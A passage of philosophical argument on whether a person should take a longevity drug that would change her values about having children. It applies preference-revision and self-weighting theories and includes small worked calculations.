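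Nebel also discusses Erin, who fails as a dancer, becomes a painter, and deliberately changes her preferences to suit her new life. Preferring painting may be good for Erin, since she will be less frustrated, but this doesn't show that a painter's life is better for her than a dancer's. Similarly, Ruth's new preference might be useful to her in a crowded world of people who live for centuries, where longing for children would be inconvenient, but this wouldn't show that she was right to rank parenthood lower.

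On Lewis's theory, Ruth should ask what she would want to want if she were fully acquainted with both lives. She could learn most from people who had raised children before they were treated, who could tell her what they remember of it and why it matters less to them now. But if the treatment has dulled their feelings, they may remember the school runs and sleepless nights without being able to recapture what made them worthwhile. Even if she knew all the facts, Ruth might want to keep her concern for children if she were untreated but not if she were treated. Lewis's theory therefore can't settle the question until someone decides whether the treated or untreated Ruth is better placed to judge.

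Under Pettigrew's rule, Ruth gives her later self a weight of *b* and her present self the rest. Her values won't change if she refuses, so the untreated life stays at 10.

Value of the treated life = (1 − *b*) × 6 + *b* × 12 = 6 + 6*b*

The treated life comes out ahead if *b* is more than 2/3. If she bases the weights on how long each set of values lasts, as in Bricker's lifetime average, the extra years have a peculiar effect:

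Treated, living to eighty: (30 × 6 + 50 × 12) ÷ 80 = 9.75

Treated, living to three hundred: (30 × 6 + 270 × 12) ÷ 300 = 11.4

The average is below 10 if she dies at eighty and above it if she lives to three hundred, even though the yearly ratings are the same. A technology that lengthens life therefore gives more weight to whatever values it creates, simply because she holds them for longer. If Ruth thinks this is unfair to the person she has been so far, she could weight her selves by how closely they are connected to her now, which would favour refusing.

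A process standard requires her to look at how the change comes about. If the drug suppresses a hormone and the concern fades before anyone has thought about it, the new values have a poor claim to replace the old. They have a much better one if treated people conclude, after thinking it over, that they used to want children mainly because life was short and they hoped to leave something behind. The concern might also fade through value drift, simply because few of their neighbours have children any more. That change could still satisfy Franklin-Hall's Revision Model if people could explain why their view had changed, but Ammann would ask whether they had any real chance to resist.

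Even an acceptable process would show at most that Ruth's new values were entitled to guide her once she had changed, not that she should start the process. If doctors warn her that the drug will suppress the hormone, and she takes it anyway to live longer, she has consented to the change without having any reason to think that children matter less. A maker who could remove the side effect ought to offer her that version of the drug, so that she could live for three hundred years and still make up her own mind about children.

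These standards all leave out the children's interests. Suppose Ruth already has a four-year-old son. With her later values, she may be content to see him once a month, and she may have reached that view by an excellent process, but he will still want his mother at bedtime. His needs give her a reason to wait until he has grown up, whichever of her values she uses to judge the rest of her life.
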